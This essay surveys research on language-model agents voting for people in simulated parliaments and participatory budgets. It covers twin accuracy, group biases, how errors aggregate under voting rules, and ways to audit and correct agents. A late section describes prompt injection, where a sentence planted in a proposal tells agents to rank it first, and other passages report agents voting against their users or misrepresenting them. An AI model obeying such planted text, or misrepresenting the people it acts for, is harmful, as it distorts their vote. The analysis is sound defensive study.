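Ahn and colleagues found that two other fine-tuned models both recovered less of people's settled views than their untuned versions. In one fine-tuned model, the spread ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.93, while the share of variation it explained through settled views fell from 4.3 to 1.7 per cent. The tuned model's answers varied almost as much as people's, but it more often assigned them to the wrong people, like the third set of agents in the example with four people.

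Models may also learn how people answer particular questions without becoming better at new ones. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, a model trained on 170 social science experiments explained 7.57 per cent of individual departures in those experiments but only 0.73 per cent in 40 others, where an untuned model explained 1.77 per cent. Park and colleagues trained their model on answers to the same questions it was tested on. The organisers of a simulated parliament could imitate this by asking some members to vote on each new motion themselves and training the agents on their ballots, but those ballots would already amount to a small opinion poll on the motion.

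### Who gets the least accurate agent

In Peng and colleagues' studies, twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle. If this carried over to a simulated parliament, the votes cast for people with less education and money would be less accurate.

Richer information reduced most of these gaps in the latest results from Park and colleagues. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. Some people are harder to predict than others, so the last column shows how much the groups differed in their own consistency over two weeks.

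| Grouping | Demographics | Interview and survey | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

By contrast, the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. According to the abstract of the earlier revised version, richer agents narrowed racial differences. In the latest version, however, agents based only on interviews had a racial gap 1.8 points wider than demographic agents, and no other change was statistically significant. Gaps between men and women never exceeded 0.8 points. The sample also included few of the people who might be hardest to represent. Only 2.3 per cent had not finished high school, although the researchers had aimed for 10.6 per cent.

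Comparisons between groups miss people who are unusual within their own group. *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* (2026) reports that agents with fixed profiles exaggerate differences between demographic groups and understate differences within them. Park and colleagues saw something similar in political attitudes, whose average correlation with ideology was 0.26 for people, 0.57 for demographic agents and 0.38 for agents with interviews and survey answers. A conservative who wants stricter environmental rules, or a liberal who opposes abortion, is therefore more likely than a typical party supporter to get an agent that votes against their views. Such people also have a stronger reason to want their own delegate, since a spokesperson for their group would not share their view.

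### Why agents do better on a topic the person has discussed

GPT-4o did far better than most of these twins when it predicted ratings in Fish and colleagues' abortion survey. When it compared different people's ratings of the same statement, it ordered 83.3 per cent of pairs correctly. Correlations can be roughly converted to this measure by assuming that answers and predictions both follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.2 then means ordering about 56 per cent of pairs correctly, 0.59 means about 70 per cent, and 83.3 per cent would take a correlation of nearly 0.9. The comparison exaggerates GPT-4o's advantage, because Fish and colleagues left out pairs with equal ratings, and people whose views are very close are the hardest to put in order.

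The remaining difference probably comes mainly from the information the models had about each person. GPT-4o had each person's opinions on abortion, a topic that also divides people sharply. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies mostly had answers to personality tests and reasoning problems, and had to predict answers about unrelated subjects. Ahn and colleagues' results on policy questions fit this explanation, although even there the model recovered only about a quarter of people's settled views.

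No study has yet compared a model's predictions with and without a person's answers on the topic, using the same people, model and measure. A useful experiment would ask people about several political topics, give the model their views on all but one, and test whether adding a few answers about the remaining topic improves its predictions there. Current evidence supports using an agent on questions close to those its person has answered, but gives little support for letting it vote on anything else. The notes given to one of Habermolt's agents would therefore need to include the person's views on the topic itself, however much else they contain.

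## How errors and strategy change the collective decision

A parliament of imperfect agents may still make the same decision as the people they represent, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. Whether they cancel out depends less on how many mistakes there are than on whether they favour one side.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose 10,000 people choose between A and B, and 5,500 of them prefer A. Each person's agent votes the wrong way 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average, A gets 4,400 votes from its supporters' agents and 900 mistaken votes from the agents of people who prefer B, or 5,300 in total. Chance typically moves this total by only about 40 votes, so A is almost certain to win.

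Now suppose the agents of A's supporters err 30 per cent of the time, while the other agents still err 20 per cent. A can expect 3,850 votes from its supporters' agents and 900 from the others. With a total of 4,750, it loses almost surely, even though agents on both sides are right far more often than wrong. The table shows A's chance of winning when 55 per cent of voters prefer it.

| Number of voters | All agents err 20% of the time | A's supporters' agents err 30%, others 20% |
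|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 73% | about 24% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A larger parliament removes the effect of random errors, but it also makes the effect of a shared tilt certain.

If a is A's true share of the voters, and e_A and e_B are the error rates of the agents representing A's and B's voters, A's expected share of the agents' votes is a(1 − e_A) + (1 − a)e_B. When both error rates equal e, A's expected lead is its true lead multiplied by 1 − 2e. In the example, a lead of 10 points becomes 6. The majority keeps its expected lead as long as e is below 50 per cent.

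When one side's agents err more often than the other's, close votes are the easiest to overturn. If the agents of B's supporters err 20 per cent of the time, an opposing majority of 55 per cent loses once its own agents err more than about 25.5 per cent of the time. For a majority of 51 per cent, the limit is about 21.2 per cent.

Agents' errors can favour one side on individual questions even if both sides have the same average error rate. Suppose a majority of 55 per cent has agents that err 30 per cent of the time on half the questions and 10 per cent on the rest, while the minority's agents do the reverse. Both sides average 20 per cent, but the majority would lose on half the questions.

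Organisers who knew the error rates could correct the total. In the example, the agents give A 47.5 per cent, and (0.475 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.2) recovers the true 55 per cent. However, organisers could learn the error rates on a new question only by asking a sample of people how they would vote. The correction also wouldn't show which ballots were wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and agents that think alike

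The Marquis de Condorcet published a closely related result, his jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter chooses independently and has a probability p above one half of being right, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. When p is 0.6, a majority of 11 people is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (2009) calls this the theorem's "light side". The "dark side" is that when p is below one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches 0.

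For a parliament of agents, the "correct" option is the one most people prefer, and p is its expected share of the votes. In the example, p is 0.53 when errors are equal and 0.475 when they are unequal, so unequal errors push p below one half and make the less popular option more likely to win.

The theorem also requires independent errors. People with different lives and sources of information tend to make different mistakes, but agents built on one model share its training and may make the same ones. Lazar and Manuali worry that using language models to represent voters could reduce this cognitive diversity. Habermolt's agents wrote similar-sounding opinions from stored notes, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

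Even slight dependence between agents greatly reduces the benefit of having many of them. If the random parts of any two agents' votes have a correlation of ρ, then the total of n agents' votes is only as reliable as the total from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 agents are only as reliable as about 99 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise this number above 100.

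One possible remedy is for agents to abstain when unsure. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) extends the jury theorem to agents of unequal ability that first estimate their own competence and vote only if they are confident enough. It proves that, under its assumptions, the majority still converges on the correct answer as the group grows.

Abstention helps a jury, whose members all want the same answer, but it may not help a parliament of delegates. Suppose the agents of 60 per cent of A's supporters toss a coin and the rest are always right, which produces the 30 per cent error rate. Among B's supporters, the agents of 40 per cent toss a coin. If all the agents that would toss a coin abstain, A loses by 2,200 votes to 2,700. This removes the random votes but leaves the gap at 500, because the coin tosses favoured neither side. It also leaves 3,300 of A's supporters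 without a vote, compared with 1,800 of B's.

### Voting rules that withstand errors

When there are more than two options, the effect of errors also depends on the voting rule. Kahng and colleagues looked for rules that are likely to give the same result from predicted rankings as from people's true ones. In their model, the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of options it puts in the wrong order. Predictions are nearly perfect when φ is close to 0 and random when it is 1.

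They proved that the Borda rule is robust to these errors. If two options' average scores are far enough apart, the chance that Borda reverses them falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. In one set of simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Borda never reversed a pair when φ was 0.3 or less. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) later proposed a conjecture about how well the rule withstands noise, called "Borda Count is Stablest".

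Kahng and colleagues also proved that a large family of other rules is not robust. These rules follow the majority's preference between each pair of options whenever those preferences form a consistent order. They include the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine applies to predicted rankings.

The proof uses a case in which equally error-prone agents bias the result. Suppose 100 voters rank five food pantries. Fifty-five rank them P, Q, R, S, T, and the other 45 rank them Q, R, S, T, P, so P beats Q by 55 votes to 45. With φ at 0.25, agents reverse two neighbouring pantries 20 per cent of the time, but reverse the first and last only about 1 per cent of the time. P's supporters rank Q just below it, so their agents often reverse the pair, while the other voters rank Q first and P last, so their agents rarely do. P's expected vote against Q therefore falls to about 44.5, and a rule that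 follows majorities will probably put Q first. Adding more voters in the same proportions makes this mistake more certain.

Borda picks Q with or without the errors, and on the true rankings Q has 345 points to P's 220. Borda is robust in the sense that errors do not change the result, but a majority may still prefer another option. With only two options, Borda is the same as majority rule, so A would still have lost the vote of 10,000. The proof also assumes that errors are independent and that φ is the same for every voter. A model that predicts some groups better than others violates the second assumption.

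### Augmented democracy in Brazil

Augmented democracy, an idea that César Hidalgo introduced in 2018, would give each citizen a software agent to help them take part in more decisions. A political party offers voters a bundle of policies, which saves them from judging each one but forces them to accept some they dislike. An agent could save voters the same work while choosing policy by policy.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea with data from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. There, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models, all now several generations old, on the choices of half the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices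 from traits such as age, education and political orientation.

LLaMA-2 7B was right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the next three models between 69 and 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models were more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the bundle rule cannot predict, with 65 to 77 per cent accuracy.

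To test collective accuracy, the researchers calculated how often each policy won its comparisons across all 267 participants, then measured how well a small sample reproduced these win rates. They used R², which is 100 per cent for a perfect linear match. A random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, gave an R² of about 30 per cent. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 others raised it to about 75 per cent. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

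One would expect this pattern if the predictions reduce random error but not bias. A sample of thirteen people is very noisy, so even biased predictions can improve the estimate, whereas a larger sample has less noise to remove. The participants were volunteers, so the study shows how well the models estimated this group's views, not those of Brazilians in general.

All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people's choices more accurately than other people's. These gaps remained even after the researchers balanced the number of people from each group in the training data. In a real vote between left and right, conservatives would have been in the same position as A's supporters in the example.

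Before fine-tuning, the models also shared a simpler error, always choosing whichever policy came first. Even after fine-tuning, some gave the same answer less than 70 per cent of the time when the order changed. If every agent sees the options in the same order, this error favours the same option across all of them. Organisers could make the error random by shuffling the options separately for each agent.

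Combining different models may not restore much diversity. When the researchers took the majority prediction of their six models, it estimated the group's preferences no better than single models did. If six models were each right 70 per cent of the time and made independent errors, a majority of them would be right about 84 per cent of the time. The lack of improvement suggests that the models made many of the same mistakes, perhaps partly because they had the same training examples.

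The study is now the first chapter of a doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. A new chapter, written with Joshua Yang and Dirk Helbing, covers political parties instead of citizens. Each agent represents a Swiss member of parliament and draws on that person's speeches, documents and votes from 2003 to 2023. Agents from the same party discuss a proposed law for five rounds while a mediator drafts a joint statement. The agents' positions must match the lawmakers' actual votes, so the agents supply only the reasons.

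Across twelve legislative projects, the statements often covered more of a party's internal viewpoints than the party's own press releases did, but mainly for parties of the left and centre. The comparison may favour the statements because the agents themselves rated how well each one represented them, and the procedure chose those with the highest average ratings.

### Participatory budgeting and absent voters

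In Majumdar and colleagues' study of the Swiss town of Aarau, agents matched few individual ballots but came much closer to matching the collective result. Each resident had divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects. The town chose the winners by the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project if its supporters' shares can cover its cost.

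A proportional rule like this one limits the damage from errors that favour one side. If the 10,000 voters in the earlier example were dividing a budget in proportion to their votes, the unequal errors would reduce A's share from 55 to 47.5 per cent, whereas under majority rule A would get nothing.

Equal shares is also stable for a reason unrelated to the agents' accuracy. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. When the researchers removed 80 per cent of the voters without replacing them, 84 per cent of the winning projects stayed the same. A close match between the projects chosen with agents and those chosen by people is therefore weak evidence, under this rule, that the agents voted as their people would.

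The agents misrepresented some people more than others. They tended to match people who favoured spending on families, public space and the environment, and to misrepresent people who wanted projects for the elderly. In the US elections, matches tended to be better for people with left-wing profiles and worse for white people. Majumdar and colleagues attribute these patterns to known biases, such as judging by feeling or undervaluing the future. They drew the links between traits and biases from earlier research, so their results show who was misrepresented more clearly than why.

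The choices of four models were also less consistent across ballot formats than people's, at 71 to 76 per cent compared with 97.1 per cent. An agent might therefore support different projects depending on whether the ballot asks it to approve them or to give them points.

The researchers also tested whether agents could stand in for people who do not vote. They took 252 Aarau voters and removed those whose survey answers suggested low political engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions. They then added agents for some or all of the removed voters and measured how much of the lost match with the full result the agents restored. If removing the voters lowered the match from 100 to 80 per cent and adding agents raised it to 90 per cent, the agents would have recovered half the loss.

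Under equal shares, agents for 94 of the 126 people with low engagement recovered up to 50 per cent more than agents for randomly chosen absentees did. The advantage was about 40 per cent for people with weak digital skills and 25 per cent for those who distrusted institutions. Agents for these groups mostly restored projects that had wrongly lost, whereas agents for random absentees mostly removed projects that had wrongly won.

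However, all 252 people had voted and completed two surveys, so they may differ considerably from real non-voters, who would also have left less information for an agent to use. Majumdar and colleagues do not advocate replacing people who choose to abstain, and they regard politically active voters as irreplaceable because the models predicted their choices poorly.

### How much people tell their agents

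The errors discussed so far come from the language model, but people also influence how well their agents represent them. In the game-theoretic model by Chen and colleagues, the group decision is the average of two agents' positions. Each person chooses how much to tell their agent, which otherwise falls back on a default view. Telling it more takes more effort, and telling it everything takes infinite effort. Each person wants a decision close to their own preference, with little effort.

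At equilibrium, where neither person can do better by changing how much they reveal, nobody tells their agent everything. People whose views are close to the default may reveal nothing, since the agent already represents them well, while people with more unusual views reveal more.

How much someone reveals also depends on the other person. If their views lie on opposite sides of the default, each reveals more to stop the other from pulling the decision away. If their views lie on the same side, each relies partly on the other's effort. The equations that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations give a simple example, with the cost of effort set to 1:

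| Preferences relative to the default | Share of the way each agent moves from the default to its person's view | Decision with agents | Decision without agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | 8/9 | 0 | 0 |
| +3 and +3 | 2/3 | +2 | +3 |

The pair who disagree get the compromise they would have reached themselves, but the pair who agree completely get a decision that neither person wants, because each left some of the work to the other.

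Chen and colleagues analyse only two people, but the problem gets worse when their equations are extended to larger groups. If everyone wants +3, each member of a group of eight tells their agent only enough to move it a third of the way from the default to +3. In a group of 18 or more, nobody tells their agent anything, and the decision is the default. Real people often vote even though one ballot rarely matters, so they may also put more effort into their agents than the equations predict. But where they don't, their agents all move towards the same default, and a larger parliament cannot remove that shared error.

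Agents can still be worthwhile in this model if taking part in person takes a lot of effort, because the effort they save may outweigh the harm of a poorer decision. Chen and colleagues find that more capable language models, which need less information, make agents worthwhile for people with more unusual views too.

### Whether exaggeration pays

People in this model can withhold information but cannot lie. Chen and colleagues therefore do not show whether exaggeration helps the person who exaggerates, but their averaging rule implies that it often would. In the earlier example, Alice wants a weekend activity that is 80 per cent introverted and Bob wants one that is 30 per cent introverted. If both are honest and their agents repeat exactly what they are told, the result is 55 per cent. Alice can raise this to 65 by claiming to want 100, and Bob can then lower it to 50 by claiming to want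 0. Neither can then move the result any closer to what they want, and anyone who stays honest while the other exaggerates loses influence.

Exaggeration can also correct an agent's error. If Alice's agent requests the midpoint between a default of 70 and the number she gives it, she has to claim 90 for it to request the 80 she wants. Bob can't correct his agent this way, because even an answer of 0 produces a request for 35. An organiser who saw only Alice's instructions could not tell whether she was trying to manipulate the group or to make her agent accurate.

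Other rules give people less reason to exaggerate. In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by having their agent vote for the one they like less. When a group chooses a point on a scale, it can take the median position instead of the average. If a third person, Carol, wants 60, the median is 60, and Alice does not move it by claiming to want 100.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more options, voters can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot under any voting rule without an element of chance, unless one voter dictates the result or some options can never win. Borda is vulnerable to false ballots even though it resists random errors. In the pantry vote, Q beats P by 345 points to 220 when everyone is honest. But if P's 55 supporters tell their agents that they rank the pantries P, T, S, R, Q, then P wins with 220 points,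 T gets 210, and Q drops to 180.

In an ordinary election, many voters would have to understand this tactic and apply it on their own ballots. With agents, a campaign could write one instruction for its supporters to copy, and their agents could follow it in every later vote. Anthropic's market experiment, in which aggressive instructions brought little benefit, did not test coordinated instructions in a vote.

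## How people can check and correct their agents

Four parties could catch an agent's mistakes. A tester can compare its predictions with answers that the person gave but the agent never saw. The person can read what the agent said in their name, the whole group can vote on the result, and an outside auditor can examine many agents together. On Habermolt, where agents join discussions for absent users, few people have made any corrections.

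### Testing an agent on answers it has not seen

Free Systems, a research group that studies AI and politics, tested how often agents voted the same way as the people who trained them. Its paper *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that 30 Stanford undergraduates first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing what their answers were for. A week later, each student trained an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 by talking to it, and the agents voted on the same proposals. The agents matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

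Two agents matched all ten votes. One student noticed that her agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, so she told it to ask the questions it expected her to find hardest. The other student told his agent to argue with his answers. Both methods may help, but ten votes are too few to show that an agent is reliable. An agent that is right 74 per cent of the time would get a perfect score about one time in 20, and the best score among 30 agents will usually be partly due to luck.

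A test also checks an agent only in the situation it imitates. A week later, the same class put its agents in a simulated legislature, where they could trade votes for tokens. One student's agent changed its position on the proposal she cared about most. She suspected that she had told it her views but not how strongly she held them, an omission that a list of yes-or-no votes would not reveal.

### Right about the group, wrong about its members

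Organisers could instead compare the agents' total with a poll of real members. If the two agree, the organisers might hope to poll fewer people next time. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) worked out when polling fewer people is justified. They call a set of digital twins statistically substitutable if combining the twins' predictions with fewer human answers gives an estimate at least as precise as the full human survey.

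Suppose 100 members answer a question and agents make predictions for those 100 and for 900 others. Among the 100, the agents predict 58 per cent support, but the real figure is 50. The agents predict 60 per cent for the other 900. Since they were 8 points too high where organisers could check, the corrected estimate is 60 − 8 = 52 per cent. The general formula is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ λŶ_i + (1/n) Σ (Y_j − λŶ_j)

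The first sum covers the N people with predictions only, and the second covers the n people who also answered. Y is a real answer, Ŷ is a prediction, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the predictions get. The example uses λ = 1.

The correction removes the agents' average bias, however inaccurate their predictions are. It makes the estimate more precise only if the predictions also help distinguish people whose answers are above average from those whose answers are below. If ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers, even unlimited predictions can replace at most a share ρ² of the human answers. Replacing a tenth of them requires a correlation of about 0.32, and replacing half requires about 0.71.

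Twins can reproduce a group effect perfectly without capturing how people who read the same wording differ from each other. Suppose two people rate a risky choice 2 and 4 when it is described as a possible gain, and two others rate it 4 and 6 when it is described as a possible loss. If the twins answer 3 for both people in the first pair and 5 for both in the second, they reproduce the two-point effect of the wording exactly, but their answers don't show who in each pair gave the higher rating.

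Wang and colleagues found this pattern in 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, using twins running on GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows four of these experiments. Each effect is the difference in answers between two versions of a question, in units of the typical spread of answers. The correlation is between the answers of people and twins who received the same version.

| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation | Human answers saved at most |
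|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Selling or buying price | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 | 0.5% |
| Arbitrary number shown first | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Lives saved as a number or a proportion | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |

The twins in the last row tracked individuals best but got the direction of the group effect wrong. The researchers also simulated studies that had collected 90 per cent of their planned answers and needed twins to make up the rest. In 500 attempts for each of the 12 experiments, at the studies' actual sizes, the twins' answers never provided enough information to replace the missing 10 per cent.

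A second dataset, on how hostile American Democrats and Republicans think the other party is towards them, should have been easier because the models knew each person's party. The highest average correlation, from GPT-5.4, was only 0.222. Human answers did correct the group estimates, and 500 of them reduced GPT-5.4's average distance from the original study's results from 26.5 points to 3.7. A poll can therefore correct a simulated parliament's total without showing whose agent was wrong, but with twins like these the organisers would have to ask almost as many people as they would without agents.

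Agents that know a person's views on the topic may let organisers drop more answers. By the same formula, organisers could drop about a third of the answers at the average correlation of 0.59 in the German household survey, though most of those questions were about facts of people's lives.

### Reading what the agent did

The person represented can catch mistakes that no score would show, such as an invented fact or the right position for the wrong reason. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes that an agent notify its shareholder of every vote and explain it, and that the shareholder be able to correct misreadings or add context. People can also question an agent before it votes. One Stanford student asked his agent what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on subjects they had not discussed. The answers showed that the agent's own questions had covered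 too narrow a range. They also included a principle he had never stated but recognised as his own, that he wanted transparency from companies more than restrictions on them.

Reading an agent's logs is of limited use to a person who cannot intervene. In the simulated legislature, students could read their agents' private logs but could not overrule the agents. One student watched her agent vote against all her preferences and found no reason for it in the log. The logs could also be misleading, because once an agent had agreed to sell its vote, the program cast the vote as agreed, whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

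Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes how 82 agents distributed a $10,000 community fund among 35 proposals in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in California. Each agent wrote down its reasons and estimated how much good each additional dollar would do. An algorithm combined these estimates into ten decisions of $1,000, and a public ledger recorded them. One owner said that the agent "did vote pretty much how I would have", and another corrected a vote. But nobody had asked the owners to confirm the allocation first. Cosmos Institute concluded that for more serious decisions people need clear ways to authorise, inspect, correct and withdraw what agents do for them.

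### What Habermolt's users corrected

Habermolt's users have most of these powers. By May 2026, Low and colleagues had recorded 140 discussions, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions on the platform. Agents usually join discussions by themselves, but a user can also send their agent to a particular one. The agent then interviews the user on that topic before joining. Agents can read all the opinions in a discussion and propose a statement if they think an important position is missing. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from the agents' rankings.

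A discussion has no final round. When someone adds a proposal, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next look at it, and recalculates the winner. Users can change their agent's notes, opinions, rankings and proposals, or withdraw an opinion, and the platform recalculates the winner after every edit.

Users are usually absent, so the platform emails them once a week. Before each email, a language model compares the agent's recent actions with the agent's notes on the user. The email starts with the action most likely to misrepresent the user and links to a page where they can edit it. This comparison can catch an opinion that departs from the notes, but not a mistake in the notes.

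Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents run on the platform and have submitted an opinion have ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, and the figures don't show which. Low and colleagues also examined 12 cases in which users told their agent what was wrong. Users saved a new version in nine cases and gave up in three. About half the complaints followed an email pointing out risky actions, so this small sample probably overstates how often people complain without a reminder.

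Several users wanted a weaker claim, such as calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. The platform may have contributed to this by instructing agents to open with a clear claim and forbidding phrases such as "on the other hand". Others wanted their agent to mention a second position alongside the first, and one user wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying." Agents did not always change their position when corrected. When a user objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the agent conceded the point but still argued for world government, and the user abandoned the rewrite.

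The platform's records also suggest misrepresentation that users did not report. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than the 33 they wrote after an interview on the topic (similarity of 0.745 against 0.649). Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were about as alike as those written from notes (0.747). Agents with longer notes wrote slightly more similar opinions (a correlation of 0.15).

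Similarity between opinions is only a proxy for how accurately they represent users. Users may really agree with one another, and those who were interviewed about the topic may differ from those who weren't. An opinion can also be unlike all the others and still misrepresent its user.

### Specific statements are easier to check

Users can object more easily to a specific statement than to a vague one. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten discussions. Two language models judged which statement each agent's user would prefer and rated, on a five-point scale, how close each statement came to a usable policy. A call for AI systems to be transparent scores 2, while a duty to publish certain documents within 30 days, with a yearly audit, scores 4. The table shows three of the methods, with the score from GPT-5.4 mini first in each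 cell and the score from Claude Haiku 4.5 second.

| Method | Preferred to an ordinary single call | Closeness to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | 62%; 93% | 2.2; 1.5 |
| Ordinary single call | 50%; 50% | 1.8; 1.4 |
| Single call told to be specific | 26%; 87% | 3.9; 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both highly representative and highly actionable, because naming who must do what will lose some supporters. The estimated size of that loss depends on which model judged the statements, and no user rated any of them. GPT-5.4 mini rated the specific statements as much less representative than Habermolt's, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them as almost equally representative.

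### A confirming vote by the group

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues proposed a confirming vote that replaces predicted ratings with real ones. The organisers adopt the model's slate only if none of the participants' own statements reveals a BJR violation. With 100 people and five places on the slate, a violation requires 20 people with a shared objection.

The vote can expose both bad drafting and bad predictions, since either could have left the 20 people out. It doesn't check individual agents, though. A person whose agent got everything wrong would have no grounds for objection if the slate happened to suit them, or if fewer than 19 others shared their complaint.

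Low turnout would further weaken the vote as a check. If a random 30 of the 100 people vote, a neglected group of 20 will cast about six ballots, but could by chance cast three or nine. People who feel ignored may also be less likely to vote. Organisers would therefore give more information by publishing the size of the largest dissatisfied group than by announcing only that the slate had passed. In the abortion pilot, at most 6 of the 100 raters preferred the same statement from the rival slate to the one assigned to them from Process 1's slate. For the slate from a single call to the model, the figure was 12.

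A bloc could try to abuse the vote by rating every statement except its own at 0. It would need 20 members to block a slate, but 20 people who agree on a statement are entitled to a place on it anyway. The bloc would gain unfairly only if another statement on the slate already suited its members.

### What an outside auditor can see

In one Habermolt discussion, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same phrase. Users could not detect this from their own agent's text, but an auditor with access to all the records could. An auditor can also rerun a vote with the options in a different order or with the models reassigned, and compare error rates between groups of people.

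Auditors would need agreed tests as well as records. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which organises public consultations about AI, is developing one such test. In CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, a tester gives a model the profile of a group, such as women aged 18 to 25 in American cities, and some of that group's real survey answers. For example, the tester might tell the model that 70 per cent of the group found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable. The model then predicts what share of the group would choose each answer to a new question, such as whether emotional bonds with chatbots are acceptable. The tester compares this prediction with the group's real answers.

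The answers come from CIP's Global Dialogues, consultations with thousands of people around the world. The framework tests whether a model is accurate, whether it adjusts when it learns more about a group, and whether it predicts all groups equally well. CIP plans to rank models by their scores, but its description of the pilot gives no results.

CIP suggests that the scores would help people decide whether to trust a personal agent. The scores could rule out a model that misjudges a person's whole group, but a good score would not show that the model can represent that person. Suppose 70 per cent of a group support a proposal and 30 per cent oppose it. A system that assigned these views to members' agents at random, in the same proportions, would predict the group's split perfectly, but each agent would have only a 58 per cent chance of matching its own person's view (0.7² + 0.3²). CIP describes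 a stricter standard for individuals, which requires that a person be unable to tell the agent's choices from their own, but the framework does not test it.

### Views that change and errors that remain

An agent's notes record what the user thought on the day of the interview. When a Habermolt user later edits an opinion, the platform cannot tell whether the agent was wrong or the user has changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user which it was. If the agent was wrong, its earlier contributions on the subject may be wrong too. If the user changed their mind, those contributions were accurate when the agent made them, and whether to reopen them can be decided separately.

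Correcting an agent's notes currently affects only what the agent does next. Earlier opinions that repeat the mistake remain until the user finds and changes each one. An agent that joins more discussions saves its user more time but leaves more to repair after a mistake. Low and colleagues propose splitting the notes into separate entries and recording which contributions each entry shaped. A user who corrected an entry could then see every vote that relied on it. That would help on Habermolt, where nothing is final, but it could not reverse a committee's decision once the money has been spent.

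Organisers could interview people again. A reader commenting on Free Systems' article proposed doing this at regular intervals or after major life events. The person who replied acknowledged the problem but doubted that people would bother, comparing the task to forced software updates. They also suggested that agents might update themselves from whatever else a person tells an AI assistant, though this would reduce privacy. The reader pointed out that people often hide their real views to fit in, so such an agent might learn the wrong ones. A simpler precaution would be for an agent to abstain or ask its user when its notes on a topic are older than a set limit.

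### Text planted to sway agents

Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read, a weakness known as prompt injection. Someone could add a sentence to a proposal that tells every agent to rank that proposal first. Habermolt's agents are exposed to this because they read what every other participant submits, and anyone can connect an agent from outside. Fish and colleagues say their own process needs protection against such attacks before it is ready for important decisions. Neither team measured how often an attack would succeed.

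The structure of a process affects how much of it a hidden instruction can distort. In Process 1, the model predicts each person's ratings from that person's answers alone, so an instruction hidden in those answers could distort only that person's predicted ratings. But the model reads many people's answers together when it drafts a statement, so an instruction in one person's answers could influence the text for everybody. An instruction inside a finished statement could affect every predicted rating of that statement.

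Testing an agent against a person's held-out answers would not reveal that it obeys instructions planted in the text it reads, unless the tester had planted instructions in the test too. A vote by people to confirm the agents' decision probably would, because people would not obey an instruction addressed to a language model. An auditor could also rerun the decision without a suspicious passage to see whether the result changes, or insert harmless instructions beforehand to see which agents obey them.

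Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* asks whether cryptography could force agents to deliberate privately before a joint vote, so that the result combines independent judgements. This would stop agents from influencing one another at the last moment. It would not help if someone planted text to manipulate them in the motion itself, which they all have to read.

### Making it likely that people check

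Most of these checks depend on people who use an agent to save time. Low and colleagues recommend asking users for corrections while they are already on the site, sending more frequent reminders, and asking more insistently when an action looks especially likely to misrepresent someone. They also accept that the main aim should be to build agents that need less correction.

Organisers could also ask users to vote instead of review. The platform would occasionally show a user one motion and ask how they would vote before revealing what the agent did. This takes less effort than finding and editing an opinion, and the agent's wording cannot influence the answer. It also applies the tester's method to the questions the agent actually has to decide.

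If 10,000 users each answered one randomly chosen question a month, the organisers would have 10,000 comparisons. For a group of 1,000 users whose agents err 20 per cent of the time, they could estimate the error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points and see whether it was higher than in other groups. They would learn much less about any one agent. Even if an agent matched its user on all 12 questions in a year, its error rate could still be as high as about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

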